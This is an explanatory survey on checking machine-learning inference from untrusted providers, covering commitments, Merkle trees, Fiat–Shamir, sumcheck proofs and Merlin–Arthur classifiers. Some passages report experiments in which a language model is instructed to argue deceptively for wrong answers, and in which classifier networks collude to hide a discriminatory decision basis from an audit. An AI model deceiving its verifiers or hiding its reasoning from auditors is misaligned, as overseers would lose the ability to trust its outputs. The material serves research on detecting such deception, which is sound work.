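# Verifying machine learning inference when the prover cannot be trusted

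## Provers, verifiers and the two ways evidence can mislead

Inference is the step in which a trained machine learning model turns an input into an output. For a large language model, the input is a prompt and the output is text. Most people who use the largest models do not run them. They are clients who send prompts to a company's servers through an application programming interface (API) and pay by the token (a word or a piece of one). Verifiable inference is the study of how these clients can check which computation produced the answer. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, express the client's question as whether Output = Program(Input), where Program is the model the client believes it is using.

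Cryptographers call the party that runs the model and supplies evidence about what it ran the prover, and the party that checks that evidence the verifier. *Verification in ML* (Kolli and Anand, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, treats the service provider as the prover and the client, or a program acting for the client, as the verifier. An auditor or a regulator can also be the verifier. The prover may be dishonest, but many schemes for checking inference work only if it is honest. A verifier that cannot assume honesty needs to detect both when the prover makes claims up and when it shows only the flattering part of a true record.

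### What the client can see

A client of a remote model sees the returned text, a count of the tokens billed and, on some services, the probabilities the model gave to its top few tokens. The provider controls everything else. In the threat model of *One Token Is Enough* (2026), the provider may serve the declared model, a degraded variant or a cheaper model, or switch among them from request to request. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists the ways a provider can save money: use a smaller model when traffic is heavy, store weights at lower numerical precision than advertised (quantization), skip layers, shorten the context, substitute a cheaper hidden prompt (the instructions a provider places ahead of the user's own), reduce the reasoning budget, or return a cached answer to an earlier, similar request. Some services also bill for reasoning tokens that they never show, and *IMMACULATE*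 (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that overstating the number of these tokens leaves no trace in the output.

Reading the answers does not help much in detecting subtler substitutions, such as a quantized version served in place of the original model. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four open models from that of their quantized versions, using 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy ranged from 48.7 to 51.7 per cent, about the same as guessing. Earlier work with the same set-up had reached about 98 per cent in telling different models apart, and about 80 per cent in telling larger from smaller models of one series, so the failure is specific to precision. Asking the model directly about its parameter count or precision got a correct answer less than 5 per cent of the time, and a false identity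 given in a hidden prompt usually carried over into the replies.

An auditor with more preparation can better detect coarse substitutions. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the auditor trains a secret pattern of word choice into each model's reasoning summaries before deployment, then tests released summaries for it. The test reliably detects a change of model family or size, but it needs the provider's participation and covers only the summary. If separate systems write the summary and the answer, a genuine summary can accompany a substituted answer.

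Substitution probably happens, at least among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", resellers that claim to pass requests on to official models. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google's own API and about 37 per cent through the three resellers audited. The fingerprints are probabilistic, so a match with another model is evidence of substitution but not proof, and the audit doesn't show how official vendors behave. An endpoint that passed could also have changed its model afterwards.

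### The cooperative prover

Suppose a provider sells a client access to model A and serves 1,000 responses over a month. Model A produced 950 of them, and model B, which costs less to run, produced the other 50. The provider claims that model A produced all 1,000. When the client asks for evidence, the provider hands over records of 100 responses that it chose itself.

A cooperative prover is one that the verifier assumes to report truthfully and completely. The term is not established, and papers tend to write "honest prover" or "trusted issuer" instead. Guan (2026) states this assumption unusually openly in *AEX*. AEX adds a signature to an API's replies so that a client can tell whether an intermediary altered the request or the response. Guan lists what the signature does not prove, including which weights ran and whether there was a hidden prompt. If the issuer is malicious, the signature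 proves only that this issuer signed. Song describes a signed receipt as a statement by the party whose cheating the client wants to detect.

The assumption has two parts, and either can fail without the other. The first is truthfulness, meaning that everything the prover claims about a computation is true. A fabricated claim, which describes a computation that did not happen as stated, violates truthfulness. The provider above makes 50 fabricated claims, one for each response that it attributes to model A but generated with model B.

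The other half is completeness, which means that the prover hands over everything that bears on the question. Selective disclosure violates it without a single false record. If the provider picks its 100 responses only from the 950 genuine ones, every record it shows is authentic and every statement about those records is true, but the client finds no faults in a service where one response in twenty is faulty. Cryptographers use "completeness" to mean the guarantee that an honest prover passes the check, so "full disclosure" is a safer name for this half.

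Research on outsourced databases makes the same distinction. *Integrity Authentication for SQL Query Evaluation on Outsourced Databases* (Zhang, Dong and Wang, 2018) reviews ways to check answers from a database that somebody else hosts. Let Q(D) be the records that a query Q should return from the data D, and R the records that the host actually returned. The result is sound if its precision, |R ∩ Q(D)| / |R|, equals 1, meaning that every returned record belongs in the answer. It is complete if its recall, |R ∩ Q(D)| / |Q(D)|, equals 1, meaning that no record is missing. If the query is "all responses served to this client", the provider's 100 hand-picked records have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1. Financial auditing makes a similar distinction. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of American companies, separates the assertion that recorded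 transactions occurred from the assertion that no transaction is missing.

A scheme can guard strictly against one way evidence can mislead and rely on the prover's goodwill for the other. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) has a language model tag each figure it quotes with a pointer to a database entry, and the display software puts a "verified" mark only on figures that match. If the database gives Philippine growth in 2024 as 5.7 per cent and the policy requires an exact match, a tagged 6 gets no mark. This is a real barrier to fabrication, provided the database is right. But the software checks only tagged figures, and the model controls which figures are tagged. The paper's theorem that correct figures will get their mark is called "completeness under honest tokens", and its remedy for untagged figures is for readers to treat a missing mark as a warning.

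### Commitments and Merkle trees

Most remedies for an uncooperative prover start by making it commit to its claims early. The basic tool is a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns data of any length into a short value (256 bits for SHA-256) and for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. To commit to a message m, the prover draws a random string r and publishes c = Hash(m‖r), where ‖ denotes concatenation. To open the commitment, the prover reveals m and r, and the verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it equals c.

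*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) gives the two properties that make a commitment useful. A commitment is binding, because the prover cannot later open it to a different value, and hiding, because it reveals nothing about the value before it is opened. If the prover commits to the message "model A produced response 417", binding prevents it from later changing A to B. Hiding depends on r, the random value hashed with the message. Without r, a client who knew that the message named either A or B could hash both versions and see which one matched.

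A commitment prevents the provider from changing its claims to suit the verifier's questions, but it does not make those claims true. The provider may have committed to a lie about response 417.

A commitment also makes the claim itself exact. "Model A" is a product name, and a provider could apply it to different weights. If the provider publishes a commitment to the weights in advance, the claim becomes "the weights behind this commitment produced the response", so the prover and verifier at least agree on what is being claimed.

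A Merkle tree lets the prover commit to 1,000 records by publishing one value instead of 1,000. With four records, the prover hashes each to get h1, h2, h3 and h4, hashes these in pairs to get h12 = Hash(h1‖h2) and h34 = Hash(h3‖h4), then hashes that pair to get the root, Hash(h12‖h34), and publishes only the root. To open record 3, it reveals the record, h4 and h12. The verifier computes h3 from the record, then h34, then the root, and checks the result against the published root. Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to an opening, so an opening in a tree with room for 1,024 records needs ten 32-byte hashes, or 320 bytes.

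Song also adds the record's address in the tree and a random salt to each leaf before hashing. The address stops the prover from presenting record 7 as record 12. The salt serves the same purpose as r above, because an opening gives the verifier the hashes of neighbouring records, and without salt the verifier could test guesses about those records' contents against the hashes.

### Commit, challenge, respond

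A committed record is useful only if the verifier can query it, and the prover must commit before it learns the query. Kolli and Anand give a classic example. A prover claims that it can colour the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour, and it wants to keep the colouring secret. It shuffles the three colours at random and commits to the colour of every point. The verifier then picks a line at random. The prover reveals the committed colours of the two points it joins, and the verifier accepts the round if they differ.

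If no such colouring exists, at least one line has ends of the same colour, and the verifier picks such a line with probability at least one over the number of lines. For example, four points with a line between every pair have six lines, and three colours are not enough, so a lying prover survives one round with probability at most 5/6. Over thirty rounds, with a fresh shuffle and fresh commitments each time, that falls to (5/6)^30, or about 0.4 per cent. The prover must commit before it learns which line the verifier will check, because otherwise it could give that line's ends different colours and ignore the rest.

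*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) applies the pattern to neural networks. The provider sends its answer with a commitment to the execution trace, which is the set of intermediate values the model computes between input and output. The client replies with a random challenge that selects a few trace values and weights. The provider opens these, and the client recomputes the corresponding steps.

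Such an exchange needs a verifier who is present and willing to supply random challenges. This is impractical for a provider with millions of clients, some of whom may want to check an answer a year later. The Fiat–Shamir method, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir introduced in the 1980s, removes the need for the verifier's message. The prover hashes its own commitment and uses the result as the challenge. In the example, the provider could hash the Merkle root of its 1,000 records together with the number 1, then reduce the result to a number between 1 and 1,000 to get the first record it must open. Hashing the root with the number 2 gives the second, and so on. Altering any record changes the root and therefore the list, so the provider cannot tailor the records to a list it already knows. Anyone can later recompute the list from the root to check that the provider opened the right records.

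The drawback is that the provider can run the procedure in private and discard results it dislikes, a practice known as grinding. If a false record has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection in one draw, a provider that makes a million independent draws has a 63 per cent chance of finding one that lets the record through. One remedy is to allow for repeated attempts when setting the number of samples. Song allows for 2^64 tries over the life of the service and sets the number of samples so that the total chance of success stays below 2^-40, about one in a trillion. Another remedy is to take the challenge from a source that the provider does not control, such as a randomness beacon, a public service that emits unpredictable values at fixed times.

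### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Cryptographers judge a proof system by two probabilities. Completeness means that when the statement is true and the prover is honest, the verifier should accept with probability 1, or close to it. Soundness means that when the statement is false, the verifier should accept with probability at most some small ε, whatever strategy the prover follows. In the colouring example, completeness is perfect because a valid colouring passes every challenge, and ε is 0.4 per cent after thirty rounds on the four-point graph. Because soundness covers every strategy, it does not assume that the prover is truthful. A scheme that offers only completeness guarantees that honest providers will pass, but dishonest ones may pass too.

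Completeness and soundness are both harder to specify for inference. Graphics processors round their arithmetic slightly differently from run to run, so a check that demanded identical numbers would reject honest providers. A scheme has to be designed to tolerate these differences if it is to be complete. Song aims for an honest service to fail no more than about once in a million responses. Soundness depends on what a scheme counts as false. Guo and colleagues call a server dishonest if it deviates on at least a fraction α of requests, and assume that a cheat worth catching deviates on 10 per cent or more. The provider with 50 bad responses in 1,000 deviates on 5 per cent, so it would escape that definition unless the auditor lowered α and audited roughly twice as many requests. Anchuri and colleagues distinguish full soundness, which holds against a provider that does anything, from "other-model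 soundness", which holds against one that simply runs a different model. They leave full soundness for large language models as an open problem.

A third property protects the prover. A proof is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing from it except that the statement is true. Formally, an efficient program with no access to the prover's secret must be able to produce a transcript that nobody can tell from the real one. The colouring protocol meets this test because the verifier sees only two different colours in random order, which it could have generated itself. Commercial providers care about this property because their weights and hidden prompts are trade secrets. Song's proofs mask them, while the openings of Anchuri and colleagues reveal some values.

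None of the three properties constrains which records the provider chooses to prove. Suppose the provider attaches a sound, zero-knowledge proof to each of its 100 chosen records. The verifier correctly accepts all of them, since model A did produce those responses, but learns nothing about the other 900. If the client instead draws the 100 at random from a committed list of all 1,000, the sample will almost certainly include some of the 50. The provider can no longer choose which records are checked, but if each record contains only its signed statement that model A was used, the client cannot detect a false one.

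We should therefore ask whether any mechanism for checking inference would expose the 50 false claims, and whether it would reveal that the provider chose the 100.

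## The case for assuming an honest prover, and where it fails

The provider in the example may not know that model B produced 50 of its responses. To a client, a fault in a large service can look like fraud. Between August and early September 2025, three bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's language model, Claude. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, one bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer prompts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts, and a third, in a compiler, sometimes dropped the most probable next token. Anthropic's own tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes.

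Hardware can also get arithmetic wrong without raising an error. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) cites studies of large server fleets that found this in about one processor core in a thousand.

A provider that wants to find such faults will cooperate with a check, so the check doesn't have to detect lies. But the client can't tell whether its provider is that kind. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and its customers have little way to confirm this.

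### Contracts and reputation

A well-known provider also has customers and contracts to lose. Suppose it gains V from a lie that goes undetected and loses L from one that is detected. Leaving aside the cost of preparing the reports, *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) derives that lying has no expected benefit when p(V + L) ≥ V, where p is the probability of detection. If one lie in ten is detected, a loss of nine times the gain is enough to remove the incentive to lie. On this view, an occasional, imperfect check will keep most providers honest.

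The argument depends on p, which is close to zero for some lies. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a provider can misreport the number of tokens even in text that the user sees. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) considers services that generate several lines of reasoning for one question, charge for each, and promise to stop according to a fixed rule. A provider can add unnecessary lines of reasoning and still report a sequence that is statistically indistinguishable from an honest one. No audit of those reports can reliably detect the overcharge, so penalties would do little to deter it.

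Reputation has a similar weakness. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes that marketplace reputation systems assume feedback is linked to the truth, whereas a platform for AI agents sees only noisy and biased complaints. Some sellers also have hardly any reputation to lose. Zhang and colleagues audited shadow APIs and identified 17 services, whose endpoints appeared in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a transparent identity ran 15 of them, only one had a valid company registration, and four had shut down by the time of writing. Contracts and reputation therefore give more reason to trust an official vendor than a reseller, and more reason to trust either about faults that customers notice than about faults they miss.

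### Signed receipts and checked figures

The strongest practical argument for assuming an honest prover is that verification then takes little computation. Guan's AEX adds very little work to an ordinary API call. The service converts the request and the response to a standard format, so that differences in spacing or field order don't affect the hashes, then hashes each and signs the pair. The client hashes its own copies and checks the signature. If the answer arrives in pieces, each new hash also covers the previous one, so a missing, extra or reordered piece changes the final value. An intermediary with a legitimate reason to rewrite a request signs a receipt for the change. In Guan's tests, which used a simulated provider on a single machine, verification took a median of 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds, depending on the scenario.

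With AEX, the client in the example would hold 1,000 signed responses. If the responses name model A, the provider could not later deny claiming to have used it, which makes a contract easier to enforce. But the 50 responses from model B would carry signatures just as valid as the other 950. Guan concedes that AEX cannot protect against a malicious issuer and suggests combining it with fingerprinting or trusted hardware. Each signed response also covers a single exchange, so an auditor who receives 100 of them cannot tell that 900 more exist.

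*Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) uses signatures against a narrower threat, a relay between an AI agent and its provider that rewrites the actions the agent is about to take. The signature covers the request and the parts of the response that determine what the agent executes. It leaves out prose, usage data and identity fields, because signing more would make the client reject legitimate traffic that a relay had only reformatted. The relay can no longer change the agent's actions, but the client gets no signed statement of which model answered or how many tokens it used.

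Proof-Carrying Numbers relies on the honesty of whoever supplies the database. The display software assigns the "verified" mark, so a model cannot fake it by printing a tick or the word "verified". The software looks up each figure in a table, which takes negligible computation compared with generating the text. Solatorio's protocol does not require a particular way of establishing who wrote an entry, although optional signatures and Merkle proofs can show that nobody has altered it since its publisher signed it.

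This division of labour is sensible for official statistics, since a statistical office has little stake in what a chatbot says about growth in the Philippines. It would fail if the provider in the example used the same software to report on its own service, with its own log as the reference set. The figure "1,000 responses from model A" would match the log and get the software's mark even if the log were false.

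### A test that the prover knows in advance

Anyone can repeat a check on arithmetic, so such checks might seem safer. Alpay and Başaran built one into published hardware benchmarks, then measured what happens when the benchmark's producer cheats.

The check uses a method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. To test a claimed matrix product C = AB, the verifier draws a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, so for n × n matrices the work grows with n², compared with n³ for recomputing the product in the usual way. If C is wrong, a single random vector misses the error at most half the time, and eight independent vectors all miss it at most 0.4 per cent of the time. To allow for rounding, the verifier accepts discrepancies up to a small tolerance, which Alpay and Başaran calibrated on each device.

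A benchmark record can include the seed that generates x, so any reader can repeat the check offline. Including the seed does no harm if the producer is honest. The check can detect a single flipped bit in an otherwise correct product. One such flip raised the discrepancy to 0.0020, above the tolerance of 0.0006.

A producer who knows x can get far more error past the check, which detects an error only if it changes the result of multiplying by x. If x is (1, 1), for instance, the check compares only the sums of the rows, so a row that should be (1, 2) passes as (2, 1). Alpay and Başaran corrupted a product by 50 per cent of its norm, a measure of its overall size, in a way that had no effect when multiplied by the published x. The discrepancy was 0.0002, and the check accepted the result. They then corrupted four copies in the same way, to represent four separate witnesses. The check accepted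 all four, and comparing them revealed nothing because they were still identical. Comparison does work if at least one witness computed the product honestly.

Deriving x from a hash of the claimed output, as in the Fiat–Shamir method, caught all four. The discrepancy rose to 0.64 on the single corrupted product. Readers can still repeat this version offline, so dropping the assumption of honesty took almost no extra effort here. That weakens the case for assuming honesty to save effort, at least for matrix products, though other neural network operations need their own checks.

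### Language models that defend wrong answers

A verifier judging an argument has no formula like Freivalds'. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, tested how well a weaker language model resists a stronger one that is lying. They used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received each question with its correct answer and an instruction to defend a wrong one. The verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, was not warned of the deception. It had up to twelve rounds in which to accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part of the argument.

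In the naive version of the test, the prover picked a plausible wrong option and argued for it. The verifier accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers, or 6.1 per cent. In the strategic version, the researchers also told the prover that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. The verifier accepted 18 answers, or 9.1 per cent. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.307). In four runs the prover failed to produce a readable reply, and the researchers counted these as rejections.

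The figures of 6 and 9 per cent cover only the two strategies the experiment tried, but soundness has to hold for every strategy. The worst strategy is at least as bad for the verifier as the worse of these two, so the results point to a soundness error of roughly 9 per cent or more and don't set an upper limit. A prover that had practised against this verifier, or that chose which questions to lie about, might do much better.

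In other runs with the same two models, the verifier's performance varied with the questions. When the prover answered GPQA sincerely, its first answer was wrong on 47 questions, and the verifier accepted 7 of these answers (15 per cent) unchanged. This rate is higher than for deliberate lies, perhaps because sincere mistakes fall on the harder questions. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder benchmark, the verifier accepted 32 per cent of false first answers and 25 per cent of true ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right.

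Zhang, Foster and Sedoc also prove a bound that holds for every prover strategy, but it requires checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim however the prover replies. In their example, a conference organiser tests whether a schedule meets 100 requirements by checking one at random each time. A faulty schedule fails each check with probability at least 1/100. An organiser who carries out 90 per cent of checks correctly needs more than 300 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting a faulty schedule to 5 per cent.

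### Merlin–Arthur classifiers

Selective disclosure is harder to guard against, because everything the prover shows is true. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studies it in image classification. A prover, Merlin, sees a whole image and selects part of it, called a feature. A classifier, Arthur, sees only that feature and has to name the image's class. The feature also serves as an explanation of Arthur's decision, because the decision is based only on that feature.

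If training rewards Merlin and Arthur only for correct answers, the explanation can be worthless. Suppose the classes are "boat" and "island", and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Merlin could show a patch of sea whenever the image contains a boat and a patch of sky whenever it contains an island. Arthur would learn this code and classify every image correctly, although the presence of sea or sky in an image is no evidence of its class. High accuracy therefore does not show that the selected features are informative.

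The remedy is a hostile prover, Morgana, that also selects real features but tries to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur does not know which prover sent a feature and may answer "don't know". Training then breaks the code in stages:

1. Morgana shows the sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur answers "island".
2. To avoid such mistakes, Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky.
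3. Merlin can no longer get a correct answer with sea or sky, so it learns to show features that Morgana cannot find in the other class, such as part of the boat.

Wäldchen and colleagues turn this into a theorem for problems with two classes. It puts a lower bound on the precision of Merlin's features. To measure precision, take a random image, let Merlin select a feature, and ask how likely another random image containing that feature is to belong to the same class. With classes of equal size, uninformative features have a precision of 0.5, and features that settle the class have a precision of 1. The bound is

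precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s/B), with r = κ/α.

Here ε_c is the completeness error, the share of images for which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's feature. The soundness error, ε_s, is the share for which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. Each error is the higher of its values for the two classes. B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller. The relative success rate, α, compares how often Morgana succeeds with how often Merlin does, on images that contain a feature Merlin uses to convince Arthur. The asymmetric feature correlation, κ, measures how much more a set of features clusters in the images of one class than in those of the other.

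If both errors are 5 per cent and B, α and κ all equal 1, the bound is 0.90, which guarantees that a feature carries on average at least 0.53 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class. If κ is 10 instead, or if Morgana succeeds only a tenth as often as Merlin, the bound drops to about 0.61 and the guaranteed information to 0.03 bits. The measured errors are the same in every case, so they are of little use without some knowledge of κ and α.

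A small artificial dataset shows why κ matters. One class has six images of one fish each, all different, and one image of six different fruits. The other class has six images of one of those fruits each, and one image of all six fish. Every fish and every fruit appears once in each class, so each has a precision of 0.5. If Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, Arthur can classify 12 of the 14 images correctly, and Morgana can fool it only on the two images that show six objects. Both error rates are 1/7, although no single feature is informative. Here κ is 6, and the lower bound on precision is 0.36, which is correct but too low to be useful.

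Wäldchen and colleagues could estimate precision directly on handwritten digits, where it always stayed above a bound calculated by assuming moderate κ and α. But Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Neural Concept Verifier* that, in general, nobody can estimate either quantity from data. Their system applies the method to larger images by having the provers choose recognisable concepts from a list, rather than pixels from the image. They measure completeness and soundness, and treat the theorem as motivation for doing so.

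There is some evidence that a large κ would be difficult to exploit. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) considers the case where Merlin and Arthur collude to use the least informative features that still pass an audit of completeness and soundness. Finding the best such selection is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm solves every case unless P = NP. If a further conjecture about finding dense clusters in networks holds, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to come within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the greatest possible deception, where m is the number of available features. For 100 million features that factor is about 10, so the theorem does not rule out a method that always achieves a tenth of the maximum. Worst-case hardness is also weak evidence about any particular dataset, and Wäldchen warns that the result does not yet imply that deception cannot happen.

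In one experiment, the method stopped a deliberate attempt to hide the reason for a classifier's decisions. Wäldchen and colleagues used census records to train the classifier, Arthur, to accept only men. Merlin could show Arthur one of twelve attributes and received a penalty for showing sex. Without Morgana, Merlin showed education for men and working hours for women, so Arthur kept discriminating while the explanation looked innocent. The researchers then required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90 per cent of the time. Under a moderate penalty, Merlin went back to showing sex. Under a heavier one, Merlin still hid sex, but accuracy fell to 45 per cent, close to chance, and the discrimination stopped. The researchers had removed marital status and family relationship from the data because both correlate strongly with sex and Merlin could have used them as substitutes.

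In that experiment the researchers controlled all three networks. A company that used such a classifier for hiring would control Merlin and Arthur, so Wäldchen and colleagues propose that an auditor bring its own Morgana. The auditor would not have to trust the company, but would need a Morgana about as capable as the company's Merlin. If Merlin can find features that the auditor's Morgana cannot, Arthur may pass the audit while he and Merlin still communicate in code.

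## The case for proving the whole computation

An auditor who uses an adversarial prover (Morgana) needs one as skilled as the company's own prover (Merlin). A cryptographic proof removes this requirement, so a client with one processor core can check a computation run by a provider with a data centre. Soundness holds against any cheating strategy the provider has the computing power to carry out.

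Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists four kinds of evidence that a server can attach to an answer: an attestation from trusted hardware, re-execution by other parties, a statistical fingerprint of the computation, or a cryptographic proof. Solberg argues that only the proof rests on cryptographic assumptions alone, and that anyone can check it at any later time without the weights. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, prefer proofs for similar reasons. Trusted hardware requires trusting the chip vendor, and re-execution requires at least one honest provider among several. Proofs avoid both requirements, but the prover must do far more computation than the inference itself takes, and usually has to change the model's arithmetic first.

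### From a network to equations

Proof systems work with equations over a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1 for some prime p, where sums and products wrap around at p. If p is 101, then 60 + 60 = 19. Most of the work in a neural network is addition and multiplication, which translate directly into these equations. Each entry of a matrix product gives an equation such as c = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. The prover fills in every variable from the execution trace and must show that the values satisfy all the equations.

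Rounding takes more care. To divide 75 by 16 and drop the remainder, the prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder t such that 75 = 16q + t. This equation holds for q = 4 and t = 11, but also for q = 3 and t = 27, so a dishonest prover could choose the result unless the system also requires t to lie between 0 and 15.

Wrapping causes a similar problem. The numbers 50 and 151 are equal modulo 101, so a prover could pass one off as the other. Solberg's system, Sable, uses a prime p of about 2.1 billion. A prime of that size suits graphics processors, but a sum inside a large model can come within a factor of four of it. Sable therefore imposes bounds that keep both sides of every equation below p. In one test, the verifier rejected a forged trace that relied on wrapping, then accepted the same forgery once Solberg removed the relevant bound.

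### One sumcheck by hand

Suppose a layer multiplies an activation matrix A by a weight matrix B. A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that the product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). In a real model the matrices have millions of entries, and the client may not have B. The sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992, reduces the claim to a single value from each of A and B.

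First, number the rows and columns 0 and 1, and write each matrix as a polynomial that gives its entries:

- A(x, k) = 1 + 2x + k
- B(k, y) = 5 + 2k + y
- C(x, y) = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy

For example, A(1, 0) = 3, the entry in the lower left of A. The polynomials also have values at points such as x = 2, where the matrix has no row. Changing one entry of a matrix changes its polynomial at almost every point, so a check at a random point is likely to detect the change.

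If C is the true product, then C(x, y) = A(x, 0)B(0, y) + A(x, 1)B(1, y) for every x and y. The check, modulo 101, goes as follows:

1. The verifier draws x = 2 and y = 3 at random. The claimed C gives C(2, 3) = 100, so A(2, 0)B(0, 3) + A(2, 1)B(1, 3) should equal 100.
2. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = A(2, k)B(k, 3) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
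4. The verifier draws k = 4 at random and computes g(4) = 144, which is 43 modulo 101.
5. The prover states that A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16. Their product is also 144, so the verifier accepts, provided these two values are correct.

Now suppose the prover claims that the last entry of C is 51 instead of 50. C(2, 3) becomes 106, or 5 modulo 101, so the prover needs a polynomial for which g(0) + g(1) = 5. It could send 40 + 24k + 2k², but at k = 4 this gives 67, not 43. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the false claim passes the check at a random k with probability at most 2/101. It also passes if the verifier draws x = 0 or y = 0, which adds slightly less than another 2/101. Sable draws these challenges from a field with about 2^124 elements, so the probability that a false claim passes is negligible.

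Larger matrices have more terms in the sum over k, but each round of the protocol halves the number of terms, so a sum of 4,096 terms takes twelve rounds. Freivalds' check also uses random numbers to catch a wrong product, but its verifier needs all three matrices. In this protocol, the verifier only needs to confirm A(2, 4) and B(4, 3).

### From the answer back to the prompt

B holds weights, so the prover can open B(4, 3) against a commitment to the weights. A holds the output of an earlier layer. The claim A(2, 4) = 9 has the same form as the claim C(2, 3) = 100, so the two parties can run another sumcheck on the layer that produced A. They work backwards through the network to the prompt, which the client knows. This layered method goes back to a 2008 paper by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum. The Fiat–Shamir method replaces the verifier's random draws with hashes, so the prover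 can produce the proof alone.

In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the prover makes a separate proof for each layer, and each proof refers to hashes of the layer's input and output. The output hash of one layer has to match the input hash of the next, so the prover cannot omit or replace a layer unnoticed. Different machines can prove different layers at once, and each machine needs memory for only one layer. An auditor short of time can check the most sensitive layers first, although Wang acknowledges that full soundness requires checking all of them.

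A language model generates its answer one token at a time, processing all the earlier text again for each new token. Proving each step separately would mean proving the early tokens repeatedly. Sable avoids this by starting the proof only after the answer is complete. One pass over the prompt and the answer together produces the model's probabilities at every position, and the prover shows that each token follows from the ones before it.

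### Lookup tables for softmax and activations

Some steps in a network require more than addition and multiplication. Activation functions such as SiLU need exponentials, and so does softmax, which attention layers use to set how much weight each earlier token gets. Expressing an exponential takes many field equations, so most systems put all permitted input-output pairs in a fixed table and have the prover show that every pair it used is in the table.

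For softmax, Sable subtracts each score from the highest score and looks up the exponential of the difference in a table, which gives it as a whole number from 0 to 1,024. It adds these numbers, looks up the reciprocal of the total, and multiplies each number by that reciprocal. Sable uses a separate table for SiLU.

To check many lookups at once, Sable uses LogUp, a method by Ulrich Haböck. A random combination turns each pair into a single number. Suppose that the table then contains 2, 3 and 5, and that the prover looked up 3, 5 and 3. The prover commits to how often it used each entry, and the verifier tests at a random Z whether

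1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) + 1/(Z − 3) = 0/(Z − 2) + 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5).

The left side has one fraction for each lookup, and the right side has one for each table entry, with that entry's count as the numerator. If the prover had used 4, which is not in the table, the left side would include 1/(Z − 4), and no choice of counts could make the two sides equal.

This argument fails if the prover makes too many lookups. In a field with p elements, p copies of 1/(Z − 4) add up to zero, so p uses of a bad value would cancel out. A Sable proof for 16,384 tokens involves about 720 billion lookups, more than 300 times p. Solberg therefore splits them into 726 groups of at most about p/2 lookups each, so no group can contain p copies.

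Tables also limit precision, but Wang found that tables of 65,536 entries changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001.

### Tying the answer to one model

Every Sable proof opens the weights against a single published commitment. Solberg insists that the verifier get this commitment from a public registry, never from the server it is checking. For a model with public weights, anyone can recompute the commitment, so the registry needs no special trust. For a closed model, the provider computes the commitment itself. The client then knows that the same weights produced every proved answer, but not that they are the weights of "model A" or that running them takes as much computation as the provider declares.

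Sable's statement also covers the prompt, the sampling and the end of the answer. The client tokenizes its own prompt and must receive the whole sequence that the model read, so it would notice a hidden prompt. The random choices in sampling depend on a number that the client supplies. The proof also shows that the answer ended because the model produced a stop token or reached the agreed limit. Without this condition, a provider could selectively disclose a response by cutting it short and still prove what remained, because the first part of a genuine answer is also consistent with the model.

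Solberg proves that, if the hash is treated as a random function, a provider that evaluates it Q times has at most about a Q × 2^-103 chance of getting a false statement accepted. Even with 2^64 evaluations, the chance is less than one in 500 billion. The theorem assumes that the committed weights lie in the permitted range. Anyone can check this for public weights, but a closed model would need an extra proof that Solberg has not built.

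### What the systems can prove

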